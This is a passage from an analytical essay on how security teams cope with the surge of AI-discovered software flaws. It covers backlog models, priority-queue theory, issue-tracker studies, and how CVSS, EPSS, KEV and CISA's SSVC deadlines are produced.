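Large companies have also coped, judging by public data. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the big US firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, but took no longer to fix the flaws reported to them. They may have had spare capacity or moved more engineers onto the work. But Mosk could only observe flaws that became public, and a month into Project Glasswing most of what its partners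 had found was still undisclosed. A backlog inside those companies could have grown without appearing in his data.

### A finite stock or a replenished one

Whether an overload passes depends on where the flaws come from. If AI is mostly finding mistakes that people made years ago, it will run out of them eventually, but if developers add new flaws as fast as anyone finds the old ones, it won't. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, puts both possibilities into one equation:

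dU/dt = η − d − χ

U is the number of hidden flaws. Each month, new code adds η flaws, people find d of the hidden flaws, and χ disappear before anyone finds them, for example because developers delete the old code. The number found is proportional to the number hidden, d = k × h × U, where h is the share of hidden flaws that people would find in a month without AI and k is how many times faster AI makes the search.

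Only a fraction θ of what people find is real and worth fixing, so arrivals to the backlog are θ × k × h × U. The backlog grows by the arrivals minus the fixes, and the team can't make more than μ fixes a month. Overload therefore begins when k passes a critical acceleration factor:

critical k = μ/(θ × h × U)

Suppose a product has 10,000 hidden flaws, people used to find 1% of them a month, half of the finds are worth fixing, and the team can fix 100 a month. Fifty flaws a month reach the team, and the critical factor is 2. If AI then makes the search ten times faster, arrivals jump to 500 a month. What happens next depends on how many new flaws each month's code adds (leaving out χ to keep things simple):

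| New flaws a month | Arrivals settle at | Largest backlog | Backlog clears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 a month | about 2,400, after 16 months | about 4 years |
| 150 | 75 a month | about 3,300, after 28 months | about 14 years |
| 300 | 150 a month | no limit | never |

Arrivals settle at θ × η, which doesn't depend on k. Better tools find the old flaws sooner, but in the long run a team receives flaws as fast as developers create them. Faster finding therefore causes a temporary overload, though it can last longer than most people stay in a job. Only new code can make the overload permanent. Faghani's own simulation adds attacks that spread between connected systems, but all its inputs are synthetic, so it can't show which row of the table is closest to reality.

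Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the browser's defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla also said that it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If AI were finding a new kind of flaw, it would be harder to put an upper limit on the total.

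Firefox's numbers show how hard it is to tell when the stock of flaws is running out. An earlier search with another Claude model, Opus 4.6, had led to fixes for 22 flaws, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mythos then found 271 more. For the team fixing them, a better model has much the same effect as a batch of bad new code, since both add to the flaws that can be found. The backlog may seem about to clear, then jump again when the next model is released.

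Two older studies, both described in *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), disagree about whether a program's undiscovered flaws become scarcer as people find them. Ozment and Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 releases over seven and a half years and found that reports of its oldest flaws became significantly less frequent. Rescorla found that flaws in two web servers, Apache and Microsoft's IIS, turned up at a roughly constant rate. Both studies predate the use of AI to find flaws, and a slow search could easily miss a decline.

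The kernel data are more useful because Beale separates flaws by the age of the code. Fixes to code less than six months old stayed at 400 to 600 a month in 2026, while fixes to code more than five years old rose from about 250 a month to about 1,400. So the surge comes mostly from old code. An old change to the kernel can't gain new mistakes, except when developers alter the code around it and expose a previously harmless problem, so the mistakes in it must eventually run out.

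The discovery of flaws shows no sign of slowing yet. Code from every year was still yielding more flaws in the latest months. The oldest code showed the largest rise, with code five to ten years old yielding flaws at four to six times its normal rate. Beale fitted three growth curves to the 2026 data and couldn't tell which fit best. They would put the rate at 5, 8 or 25 times normal by the end of 2027. Stenberg, a curl maintainer who calls curl's code some of the most scrutinized in the world, reported in October that the rate of reports was not slowing down.

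The rate at which new code adds flaws is harder to estimate. Beale found that ordinary changes made since October 2025 needed fixes at only 1.1 to 1.2 times the usual rate. But people may have been too busy with old code to examine new code closely, in which case its flaws will turn up over the next year or two. AI also lets developers write much more code, which could raise η even if each line is as good as before.

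On balance, the evidence fits a long but temporary overload better than a permanent one, at least for mature projects like the kernel, whose developers were keeping pace before 2026. I wouldn't extend that conclusion to young software that changes every week. Even if the overload is temporary, a team in the first row of the table spends four years with more flaws than it can fix and has to leave some of them until last.

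## How much can fixing in priority order achieve under overload?

An overloaded team can still choose what to fix next. Suppose a team can fix 100 flaws a month but 150 arrive, 10 of them urgent, and the team always takes urgent flaws first. Queueing theorists call this a priority queue. An urgent flaw waits only for the job in progress and any urgent flaws that arrived before it, and with ten a month there are rarely any ahead of it.

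When the team fixes urgent flaws first, work on one starts after 8 hours on average. This is still true a year later, when 600 ordinary flaws are open and a new flaw in a first-come queue would wait six months. Ordinary flaws wait only a little longer. The team has time for 90 of them a month, so one that arrives after a year waits 6.7 months instead of six.

### How long each class waits

The standard formula comes from Cobham's *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954). For each class of flaws,

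average wait = R/((1 − a)(1 − b))

R is the average time left on the job in progress when a new flaw arrives. The combined load of all higher-priority classes is a, and adding this class's own load gives b. For the top class, a is 0.

A team below full load might receive 10 urgent and 80 ordinary flaws a month, with exponentially distributed fix times averaging 0.3 days. The team is busy 90% of the time, and a job in progress has 0.3 days left on average, so a new flaw waits an average of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 days for the current job to finish. If the team then fixes urgent flaws first, without interrupting jobs in progress, urgent flaws wait 0.27/0.9 = 0.3 days on average and ordinary ones wait 0.27/(0.9 × 0.1) = 3 days. In a first-come queue, both would wait 2.7 days on average, so priority order saves each urgent flaw an average of 2.4 days and delays each ordinary one by 0.3 days.

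The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Queue with priorities* gives the general rule, Kleinrock's conservation law. The sum of each class's wait multiplied by its load is the same for every order of work that never leaves the team idle while a job is waiting. In this example, the sum is 2.43 with or without priorities.

At 150 arrivals the total load is 1.5, and putting that into R gives an urgent wait of 12 hours, which is wrong because a team can't be busy 150% of the time. Cobham originally stated that his formula also held for a permanently overloaded queue, but he withdrew the claim in *Letter to the Editor—Priority Assignment* (1955) after John Danskin pointed out the mistake.

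Kesten and Runnenburg (1957), in *Priority in Waiting Line Problems. I*, gave the result for overload, though without a proof. R must count only work that the team actually does. The top classes count with their full load. The first class that brings the combined load to 1 or more counts only with the time left over for it, and the classes below it don't count at all, because the team never gets to them. In the example, the team spends 10% of its time on urgent flaws and 90% on ordinary ones, so R is 0.3 days and the urgent wait is 0.3/0.9 of a day, or 8 hours. (The overload formula in Encyclopedia of Mathematics has a subscript that looks like a misprint, since taken literally it would have this team busy 110% of the time.)

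If the team won't interrupt a job, an urgent flaw still has to wait for any lower-priority job in progress, as Virtamo notes in *Priority queues*. When one job in a hundred takes 10.2 days and the rest take 0.2, as in the earlier example, the average urgent wait rises from 8 hours to two days. A team that drops ordinary work as soon as an urgent flaw arrives can cut that wait to about 5 hours.

### When ranking stops protecting anyone

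Under a fixed priority order, a class has a finite average wait if the combined load of that class and every class above it is below 1, whatever the total load. If that combined load is 1 or more, the class has no stable wait. Suppose 120 of the 140 ordinary flaws are of medium importance and 20 are of low importance. The team then fixes 90 medium flaws a month and never gets to a low one while the overload lasts.

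Triage stops working when the top class itself fails the test:

urgent flaws a month × average time per urgent fix ≥ the team's working time a month

If all arrivals rise tenfold, the team receives 1,500 flaws a month, 100 of them urgent. The urgent flaws alone now fill its capacity, and their backlog has no stable size. At 110 urgent flaws a month, the backlog would grow by ten every month. Ranking still helps somewhat, because the team spends all its time on urgent flaws instead of the fifteenth it would spend on them in a first-come queue. But people who report urgent flaws can no longer expect a quick fix.

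The team can restore the protection by making the top class smaller. If it can pick out the 20 worst of the 100 urgent flaws, those 20 wait about 9 hours. The team therefore needs finer distinctions between flaws as the overload gets worse, and a score that gives many flaws the same value won't provide them.

The size of the top class also depends on how generously the score hands out its highest ratings. If urgent fixes take as long as others, the load of the top class is the total load times the rule's effort, the share of flaws it selects. Protection therefore lasts only while

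effort < 1/ρ

A rule can put up to two thirds of all flaws in the top class before it fails at a total load of 1.5, but it must keep that share below 6.7% at a load of 15. The table shows what happens to the ten urgent flaws when other flaws get urgent scores too.

| Flaws rated urgent, out of 150 a month | Load of the top class | Average wait | Rise in arrivals at which protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
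| 10 | 0.1 | 8 hours | 10-fold |
| 30 | 0.3 | 10 hours | 3.3-fold |
| 60 | 0.6 | 18 hours | 1.7-fold |
| 90 | 0.9 | 3 days | 1.1-fold |
| 120 | 1.2 | no limit | already failed |

Generous ratings do little harm at first. A team that rates 60 flaws a month as urgent still starts on each within a day, and it may not notice that it has lost most of its safety margin. Real ratings can be more generous than any in the table. Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If maintainers put all such findings first, prioritizing would stop protecting any of them at a total load of 1.09 under Claude's ratings and 1.95 under their own.

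### Flaws that gain priority as they age

Few teams are comfortable with never fixing a whole class of flaws, so they may raise a flaw's priority as it ages. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, studied this approach for hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared fixed priorities with a rule that raises every patient's priority during the wait, and does so faster for urgent patients.

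With spare capacity, the second rule gets everyone seen in reasonable time. In overload, it makes every class wait longer and longer, including the most urgent. In one of their simulations, the load jumped from 0.7 to 0.999 under the second rule, and all three queues grew long. After a switch to fixed priorities, only the lowest class still had a long queue. They recommend letting the upper classes gain priority with time but keeping the lowest class permanently below them.

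Deadlines have a similar effect if the team works in order of due date. Suppose our team gives urgent flaws 15 days and ordinary ones 90. The team fixes urgent flaws first for about seven months, until the oldest ordinary flaws have waited 75 days and fall due before new urgent ones. After a year, urgent flaws wait about 50 days, and the wait keeps growing. Deadlines like these are safe for urgent flaws only if the team is willing to miss the deadlines for ordinary ones.

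### Priorities in real issue trackers

Stucke looked for these effects in public records. The main samples are 2,000 issues from the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects, 2,000 bugs from Mozilla's tracker and 163 CVEs that the software company Red Hat had fixed. Each Apache project or Mozilla component counts as one queue. The Apache and Mozilla entries appear, from the paper's description, to be general issues and bugs, so they are better evidence about the people who fix security flaws than about the flaws themselves.

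About 94% of Apache's issues and nearly all of Mozilla's arrived in queues with an estimated load of 1 or more. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in queues that were shrinking. But Stucke estimates load by comparing arrivals with completions, so a project can appear overloaded because it leaves unimportant issues open forever. Stucke finds signs of this in both trackers, where issues that had been open and inactive for at least a year made the backlog about 1.8 times as large. Some of the overload may therefore be work that nobody intends to do.

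Stucke then tested whether severity labels affected how quickly issues were fixed, using a measure called AUC. An AUC of 0.5 means the labels distinguish quickly fixed issues from slowly fixed ones no better than chance, and 1 means they do so perfectly. Apache scored 0.505, Mozilla 0.643 and Red Hat 0.785. Apache's contributors seem to have mostly ignored the labels when choosing what to fix, and a priority queue can't get urgent work fixed sooner if people don't follow the order.

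Red Hat has a formal process with target times, Mozilla has company staff who triage bugs, and most Apache projects rely on volunteers. Stricter management may therefore make priorities count, but Stucke warns that the three also differ in products, staff and kind of data. Stucke also says that the confidence intervals of neighbouring systems overlap, but in the paper's own table they don't (Mozilla's ends at 0.678 and Red Hat's begins at 0.702). The differences are probably real, though nobody knows what causes them.

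To estimate what ranking could achieve, Stucke replayed the records with the most severe issues first and the total capacity unchanged. In this simulation, critical issues were resolved 227 days sooner in Apache and 59 days sooner in Mozilla. Apache's critical issues had taken 265 days on average, so if the two figures are comparable, the new average would be about 38 days. The replay assumes that time spent on one issue could have gone to any other issue in the same project, which is doubtful if an issue was waiting for its reporter to answer a question. The Mozilla figure deserves less weight because Stucke gives its observation window as 31 days, and it isn't clear how a window that short can show a 59-day reduction.

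The only real changes in the study are in two Apache projects that went from overload to a shrinking queue. The median time for critical issues fell from 47 days to 15 in Mesos in 2017, and from 277 to 71 in Falcon in 2013. Compared with 13 other Apache projects, the improvement was 116 days by one method and 90 by another. Two projects are too few to show a cause, and a queue can also shrink because people lose interest in the software and stop reporting issues. These cases also don't test ranking, because the change was in the load.

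Stucke also tried to predict how long each issue would take, so that teams could set realistic deadlines. Models that used the state of the queue did little better than using the project's usual time. One method met its target accuracy only by allowing up to 5,223 days, more than 14 years.

### Reserving time for critical work

A team can reserve part of its capacity for critical issues instead of relying on people to follow a priority order. Stucke calculated what this would do for Apache, where 14.8% of issues were critical.

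| Share of capacity reserved | Load on the reserved part | Average time to resolve a critical issue |
|---|---|---|
| 19.7% | 0.9 | 640 days |
| 25.4% | 0.7 | 137.5 days |
| 35.5% | 0.5 | 46.7 days |
| None (observed) | – | 265 days |

The rows imply that critical issues need about 18% of Apache's capacity. A reservation of 19.7% barely covers this, and the average time is more than twice as long as with no reservation. The reserved capacity is a small separate queue, so a reservation can confine critical issues to a queue that is almost full, while all other issues share the remaining capacity.

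These figures also come from a model, and the last one can't be right as it stands. Stucke assumes the average critical issue needs 123.3 days of work, but treats the reserved staff as a single very fast worker, so that fifteen people finish one issue fifteen times sooner. If each issue occupied one person, the average resolution time could never fall below 123 days. The usual approximation for queues with several workers then gives roughly 610, 170 and 126 days. The 123.3 days overestimate the work, because they come from resolution times in shrinking queues and include some waiting. Stucke also capped the longest 1% of times, which shortens the estimated waits.

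In theory, reserving capacity is a weaker measure than severity-first ordering if people follow the order, although Stucke calls it stronger. In the same model, which has one fast worker, strict priority for critical issues would give an average of about 20 days by the overload formula, because critical issues could use all the capacity whenever they needed it. A reservation makes more sense where people don't follow the order, as in Apache.

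The typical critical issue would gain little from either, because Apache's median resolution time was already 17 days. The mean was 265 days because a minority of issues took years. The reserved lane would also be slower than the model predicts if urgent flaws arrived in clusters. Stucke found a weak tendency of this sort among JavaScript packages, where flaws were more common in packages that depend on each other (a correlation of 0.083).

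### Who can fix what

Both calculations assume that anyone can fix any issue, or at least any issue in their own project. Usually only a few people know a given piece of code or have permission to change it. When Stucke allowed each Apache project to reserve at most 25% of its own capacity, 49.5% of critical issues belonged to projects that could keep up with them. With a 50% limit, 82.5% did.

Even if every project put all its capacity into critical issues, 4.7% of those issues would still belong to projects that couldn't keep up. Triage no longer works for those projects. The other 95% of critical issues belong to projects that have capacity to spare after fixing them, so strict ranking could still protect them.

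Projects can also help each other. Stucke counted one project as a possible helper for another if enough of the same people had resolved issues in both, and let helpers lend only spare capacity within the 25% limit. The table shows the share of critical issues that projects could keep up with at five organisations with public trackers.

| Organisation | Projects with no possible helper | Share covered without help | Share covered with help |
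|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 75% | 49.5% | 53.1% |
| Red Hat | 71% | 51.4% | 55.2% |
| Qt | 25% | 12.8% | 98.1% |
| MongoDB | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| MariaDB | 0% | 14.2% | 14.2% |

Qt and MariaDB look equally bad in the column without help, but reassigning people would do more for Qt, which has people with spare time who know the code but work on the wrong projects. Hiring would do more for MariaDB, because its projects could all help each other but none has spare time. These estimates are rough, since someone who once fixed a bug in a project may not be free to fix another, and about a quarter of Apache's issues and almost half of Mozilla's had no recorded assignee.

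### Checking findings takes the same people

So far we have assumed that the team knows which flaws are urgent when they arrive. In practice, someone has to check each finding first, often the person who would otherwise be fixing flaws. This checking comes before even the most urgent fixes, because the team can't prioritize a flaw until it knows what the flaw is.

Suppose the team receives 300 findings a month, of which 150 are real flaws and 10 are urgent, and that each check takes 0.05 days, a little over an hour. Checking takes 15 of the team's 30 days. Urgent fixes take 3 more, and the 12 days left are enough for 40 ordinary fixes. The condition for protecting urgent flaws becomes

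findings × time per check + urgent flaws × time per urgent fix < the team's working time

If the mix of findings stays the same, this fails at 500 findings a month. With checking, a team can absorb a rise of only two thirds, instead of the tenfold rise it could have absorbed otherwise. Checking takes a larger share of the work in some projects. In curl, where fixes are usually quick, it may well take more of the maintainers' time than fixing does.

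A team can postpone this point by checking faster, but then it will rank worse. Faghani puts this into a formula. Triage load, L, is the number of flaws worth fixing that arrive, divided by the number the team can triage in the same time. When L is above 1, the quality of triage is

Q = 1/(1 + γ(L − 1))

where γ sets how fast quality falls. If γ is 1, a team with three times as many flaws as it can triage has a quality of one third. Faghani then divides the danger from every open flaw by Q, so it triples. The formula is an assumption, and Faghani doesn't fit γ to any data. It probably understates the load too, since L leaves out false alarms, which also take time to check.

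I know of no measurement of how much ranking suffers when a team is overloaded. The closest evidence is Beale's comparison of how Linux kernel fixes were reviewed in April to September 2025 and in the same months of 2026. For fixes to code more than six months old, recorded reviews per reviewer rose from 4.2 to 7.2, and the share of fixes with a recorded review fell from 54% to 49%.

Another of Beale's figures suggests a limit on how many fixes people can check. The number of bad fixes that developers caught within 30 days was about 29 a month in 2025 and between 24 and 37 a month from May to September 2026, although there were two to three times as many fixes in the later period. Either people can check only so much new work, in which case the missed mistakes will turn up later, or the new fixes are better or simpler. Beale expects the next year or two to show which is true.

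Ranking mistakes cause much longer delays under overload. Suppose a rushed team files one urgent flaw in ten as ordinary. At a load of 0.9, the misfiled flaw waits 3 days instead of 0.3, which hardly matters. At a load of 1.5, after a year of overload, it waits 6.7 months, and the average wait for urgent flaws rises from 8 hours to 20 days. Most urgent flaws would still be started within a day, so the median would not show the problem. Apache's critical issues have a similar pattern, with a median of 17 days and a mean of 265, though mislabelling is only one possible reason.

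## How are severity scores and exploit-probability scores produced?

An urgent flaw with the wrong rating can wait for months in an overloaded queue, so it matters who rates flaws and how. Most teams take a severity score (CVSS) from whoever published the flaw, an exploit-probability score (EPSS) from a model that a company runs daily, and a listing of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) from CISA. Some then use a decision table to turn facts like these into a deadline.

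### CVSS

An analyst who scores a flaw under CVSS version 3.1, which is still in wide use, answers eight questions called the base metrics. Each answer has a fixed value. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list them:

| Metric | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Attack vector: where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85, nearby network 0.62, on the machine 0.55, physically present 0.2 |
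| Attack complexity: does the attack need preparation? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges: what account does the attacker need? | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
| User interaction: must somebody else do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| Scope: can the damage cross a security boundary? | No or yes (changes the formula) |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

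If the damage stays inside the boundary, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, combine the values like this:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

The severity score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

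For the Ghost flaw, the questions about access are easy to answer. Any visitor could attack over the internet with no preparation, account or help from a user, so exploitability is 3.89, the highest possible value. Impact takes more judgement. The attack reads the database, which is a high loss of confidentiality. If an analyst counts only that loss, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the score is 7.5, which CVSS labels "high". But the stolen key also lets the attacker rewrite the site. Counting that as a high loss of integrity raises the score to 9.1, which is "critical", and adding a low loss of availability raises it to 9.4.

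The last two scores match those in Anthropic's report and the published advisory. A disagreement over one or two answers is enough to explain the gap, though the analysts may have reasoned differently, since other answers can produce the same scores.

The formula looks arbitrary because FIRST, which maintains CVSS, worked backwards to get it. In 2014 and 2015 its experts took a set of real flaws, answered the questions for each and sorted the flaws into severity levels. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that put every flaw in the right range of scores, but no equation did so exactly. Mell and colleagues note that the specification does not explain the constants, or why a term is raised to the 15th power in the version of the formula used when damage crosses a boundary.

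CERT/CC objected in 2018 that the formula multiplies the answers as if they were quantities, which is unjustified because they are only rankings ("low" is less than "high"). Mell and colleagues tested whether the formula works anyway. Twelve of FIRST's experts compared 66 common combinations of answers, and the researchers merged the experts' rankings by a vote. The official scores were on average 0.13 points away from the nearest set of scores that agreed with the merged ranking. The formula therefore reproduces its maintainers' opinions well, which answers part of CERT/CC's objection, but the test did not measure whether those opinions match the harm that flaws do.

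Those 66 of the 2,592 possible combinations covered 90% of the flaws in the US database. If that still held in 2025, an average of about 650 new CVEs shared each combination and therefore a score. CVSS gives little help to an overloaded team that has to pick the worst 20 of its 100 urgent flaws.

The base score ignores attackers' interest and what the affected machine does, so CVSS "is not a measure of risk", according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page. FIRST provides additional metrics for these things, and its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) introduces labels that show whether a score includes them. A score from the base metrics alone is a CVSS-B, and one that also covers threats and the deployer's environment is a CVSS-BTE.

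FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification sets the additional metrics to the worst case if nobody fills them in. This default is cautious, but deployers who use published scores unchanged will see many flaws rated higher than they would be after a look at their own systems.

### The National Vulnerability Database stops scoring everything

The organisation that issues a CVE, which may be the company that made the software, often supplies a base score. Until April 2026, analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also tried to give every CVE a score of their own. They also recorded the type of mistake and a machine-readable list of affected products, which scanning tools can use to find the flaw on a company's computers.

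NIST (2026) ended this on 15 April. CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 new ones appeared, a load of about 1.15 new CVEs for each one processed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth, who told a conference on 15 April, "Our ability to keep up is just not there."

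NIST now runs what is in effect a priority queue. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* page names three groups that its analysts still cover:

- flaws in KEV, which they aim to process within one business day of the listing
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a presidential order defines it, such as programs that run with special privileges or control access to data. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists operating systems and login systems among the examples.

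Everything else still gets an entry, labelled "lowest priority". NIST also moved its unprocessed CVEs from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw, which it will do as resources allow. NIST no longer routinely adds its own score where the issuer has already given one.

This makes it less likely that anybody will correct a company that underrates its own flaw. The missing product lists may matter more, because a scanner that relies on NVD data can miss a flaw in a little-known program, and the deployer can't rank a flaw they don't know about. NIST hopes to automate more of the work. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August the agency asked the public 30 questions about how to do so, with answers due by 13 October.

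### How EPSS makes a prediction

EPSS starts from data rather than expert opinion about severity. Its developers collect facts about each CVE and, separately, sightings of exploitation activity, meaning signs that somebody tried to use the flaw against a real system. They then train a model to relate the two. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, they refresh the facts every day and rerun the model on every published CVE. FIRST publishes the scores for free.

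The sightings serve as labels, the correct answers the model is trained to predict. Many come from intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with signatures, the patterns of known attacks. Since version 4, the labels have also included malware activity and detections on individual computers. Empirical Security has evidence of activity against around 12,000 flaws each month.

The inputs to EPSS include the product, the type of mistake and the CVSS answers. The model also uses signs of attention, such as published exploit code, mentions on hundreds of websites, and reports on HackerOne, a platform where people submit flaws to companies. CVE records are now a backup source for the product lists and scores that used to come from NVD, so NIST's retreat should affect EPSS less than it otherwise would have.

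Version 1 used logistic regression, with a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₆x₁₆

Here p is the probability, each x is one fact about the flaw, and training sets the weights b. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds. Unless the developers add a special term, each fact multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of the other facts. For example, published exploit code has the same effect on the odds for an obscure plugin as for Windows.

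Version 2 replaced this with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts flaws by asking questions such as "is there public exploit code?" and, if so, "is the product widely used?" The effect of one fact can therefore depend on another. Boosting means building many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up their outputs and converts the total into a probability. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company that supplies data to EPSS, explains that training stops when more trees no longer improve the predictions. The trees predict better than the old formula, but it is no longer possible to see why a flaw got its score by reading the model, as it was with the formula's sixteen weights.

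| Version | Daily scores from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 variables. Predicted exploitation in the first year after publication |
| 2 | Early 2022 | Over 1,000 variables and boosted trees. Predicted the next 30 days |
| 3 | March 2023 | About 1,500 variables |
| 4 | March 2025 | Sightings from malware and individual computers, and data from web mentions |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better tuning, calibration and detection of exploit code |

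The details of the early versions come from Empirical Security and the version 3 paper, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scores more than 318,000 CVEs and ranks exploited flaws better than version 4 on the same data.

A model is well calibrated if, among all flaws it scores at 10%, sensors detect activity against about one in ten over the next 30 days. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged, so a team that only works down the list from the top doesn't need calibrated scores. A team does need them to estimate how many of its flaws will attract attacks. For example, if it has 200 flaws with a calibrated score of 5%, it can expect about ten to attract attacks.

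The 30-day window is short for a team with a long backlog. In the earlier example of an overloaded team, an ordinary flaw that arrived after a year waited 6.7 months for a fix. If it had a 5% chance of a sighting each month, independent of other months, the chance of at least one sighting during the wait would be about 29%. The true figure is probably lower, because attackers tend to return to the same flaws, but still likely well above 5%. Scores also change daily, so a team should re-rank its old flaws along with the new ones.

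### What the EPSS probability refers to

CERT/CC (2022) published a critique of EPSS by a member of FIRST's own working group on the system. At the time, the EPSS website described the score as the "probability that a software vulnerability will be exploited in the wild". The CERT/CC author called this description misleading and wrong, and translated it, as far as he knew, into what the data for version 2 measured:

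- a "software vulnerability" was a CVE with a CVSS version 3 rating in NVD
- "exploited" meant that an attempt had set off an intrusion detection signature
- "in the wild" meant on the network of a customer who shared data with one of two security companies, AlienVault and Fortinet

Only about 10% of CVEs had a signature, so attackers could use any of the others every day without producing a sighting. The model trains on labels based on these sightings, so if sensors miss attacks on some type of device, it will also give low scores to new flaws in that type of device. CERT/CC saw signs of this with internet-connected gadgets, where flaws that attackers were known to be using often had low scores.

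In the critique, the author also guessed that the sensors were mostly on the networks of ordinary mid-sized offices in North America, and he advised against using EPSS to protect the control systems of factories, hospitals or infrastructure. He also complained that only a handful of people could see the code and data, so even members of the working group had to rely on the published performance figures.

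I find the objection about meaning convincing. Good calibration doesn't answer it, because calibration compares the scores with the attacks that sensors detected. If sensors missed half of the flaws under attack, a perfectly calibrated score would be about half the true probability.

FIRST has partly accepted CERT/CC's point. It now describes EPSS as estimating "exploitation activity being observed", which is close to what CERT/CC said the score measured. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, first published in June 2022, adds that EPSS covers only the threat and that a full risk analysis needs other methods. The data have also become broader, with the new sightings in version 4 and contributors such as F5. But if no contributor's sensor recognises an attack, EPSS still treats it as if it had not happened. Deployers should therefore still follow CERT/CC's advice to check EPSS against attacks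 on their own networks and to use a high score as one input to a decision.

### What a KEV listing date means

KEV had 1,814 entries with deadlines in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, or about 0.6% of the CVEs that EPSS scores. EPSS has sightings for far more flaws, 12,000 a month, partly because a sensor can record a failed attempt automatically, while CISA decides on each listing and requires a remedy as well as evidence.

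The listing date is the day CISA added the flaw. Attacks may have started days or years earlier, because somebody first had to notice one, work out which flaw the attacker used and get the evidence to CISA. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that on 20 November 2026 CISA listed CVE-2025-42884, a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver portal software whose identifier dates from the year before. It isn't clear from the listing whether attackers had been using the flaw for a year or had only just begun.

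The dates can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to measure how quickly attackers act, because the time from publication to listing is usually longer than the time from publication to first attack. KEV also doesn't record how common the attacks are. When CISA gave agencies until a Thursday in October to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, the extent of successful attacks was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

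### Decision tables and Directive 26-04

CERT/CC's alternative to CVSS is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which dates from 2019. An analyst answers a few questions in words, then looks up the combination of answers in a table that gives the action to take. The method doesn't multiply rankings together, and anyone who disagrees with an outcome can see which answer led to it. It is "stakeholder-specific" because maintainers and deployers can use different tables.

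CISA adopted an SSVC table in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it issued to civilian federal agencies on 10 June 2026. It has four questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines in detail:

1. Is the flaw in KEV?
2. Is the machine publicly exposed, so that untrusted people can reach it over a public network?
3. Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
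4. Would the attacker gain total control of the software, or only partial control?

CISA's directive, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, counts an attack that reliably reveals login credentials as total control and one that only makes the software unavailable as partial control. For every CVE, CISA publishes whether it is in the KEV catalog, whether attacks can be automated, and how much control they give, but each agency has to work out which of its own machines are exposed.

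The sixteen possible combinations lead to these deadlines, in calendar days:

| Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
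| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |

If the directive had already applied in February, an agency running its public blog on Ghost would have had three days to fix the Ghost flaw. The blog would have been exposed to the internet, and CISA had marked the attack as automatable and as giving the attacker total control, with no known exploitation. The deadline would have fallen more than two months before XLab saw the first attack. If the agency had used Ghost only for an internal newsletter, it would have had 60 days. Taking the public blog off the internet would also have moved the deadline to 60 days, because the directive lets deadlines change with the facts.

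The SAP flaw has a CVSS score of 6.5, so a team that fixed everything rated 7 or above would leave it alone. But because it is in KEV, an agency has at most 14 days to fix it, or three if the attack can be automated and gives total control. Trent describes the flaw as letting attackers read or change information, which sounds like partial control. If so, an agency would have 14 days to fix an internal portal. For an exposed one, it would have three days if the attack can be automated and 14 if it can't. CISA set a deadline of 23 November, three days after listing the flaw.

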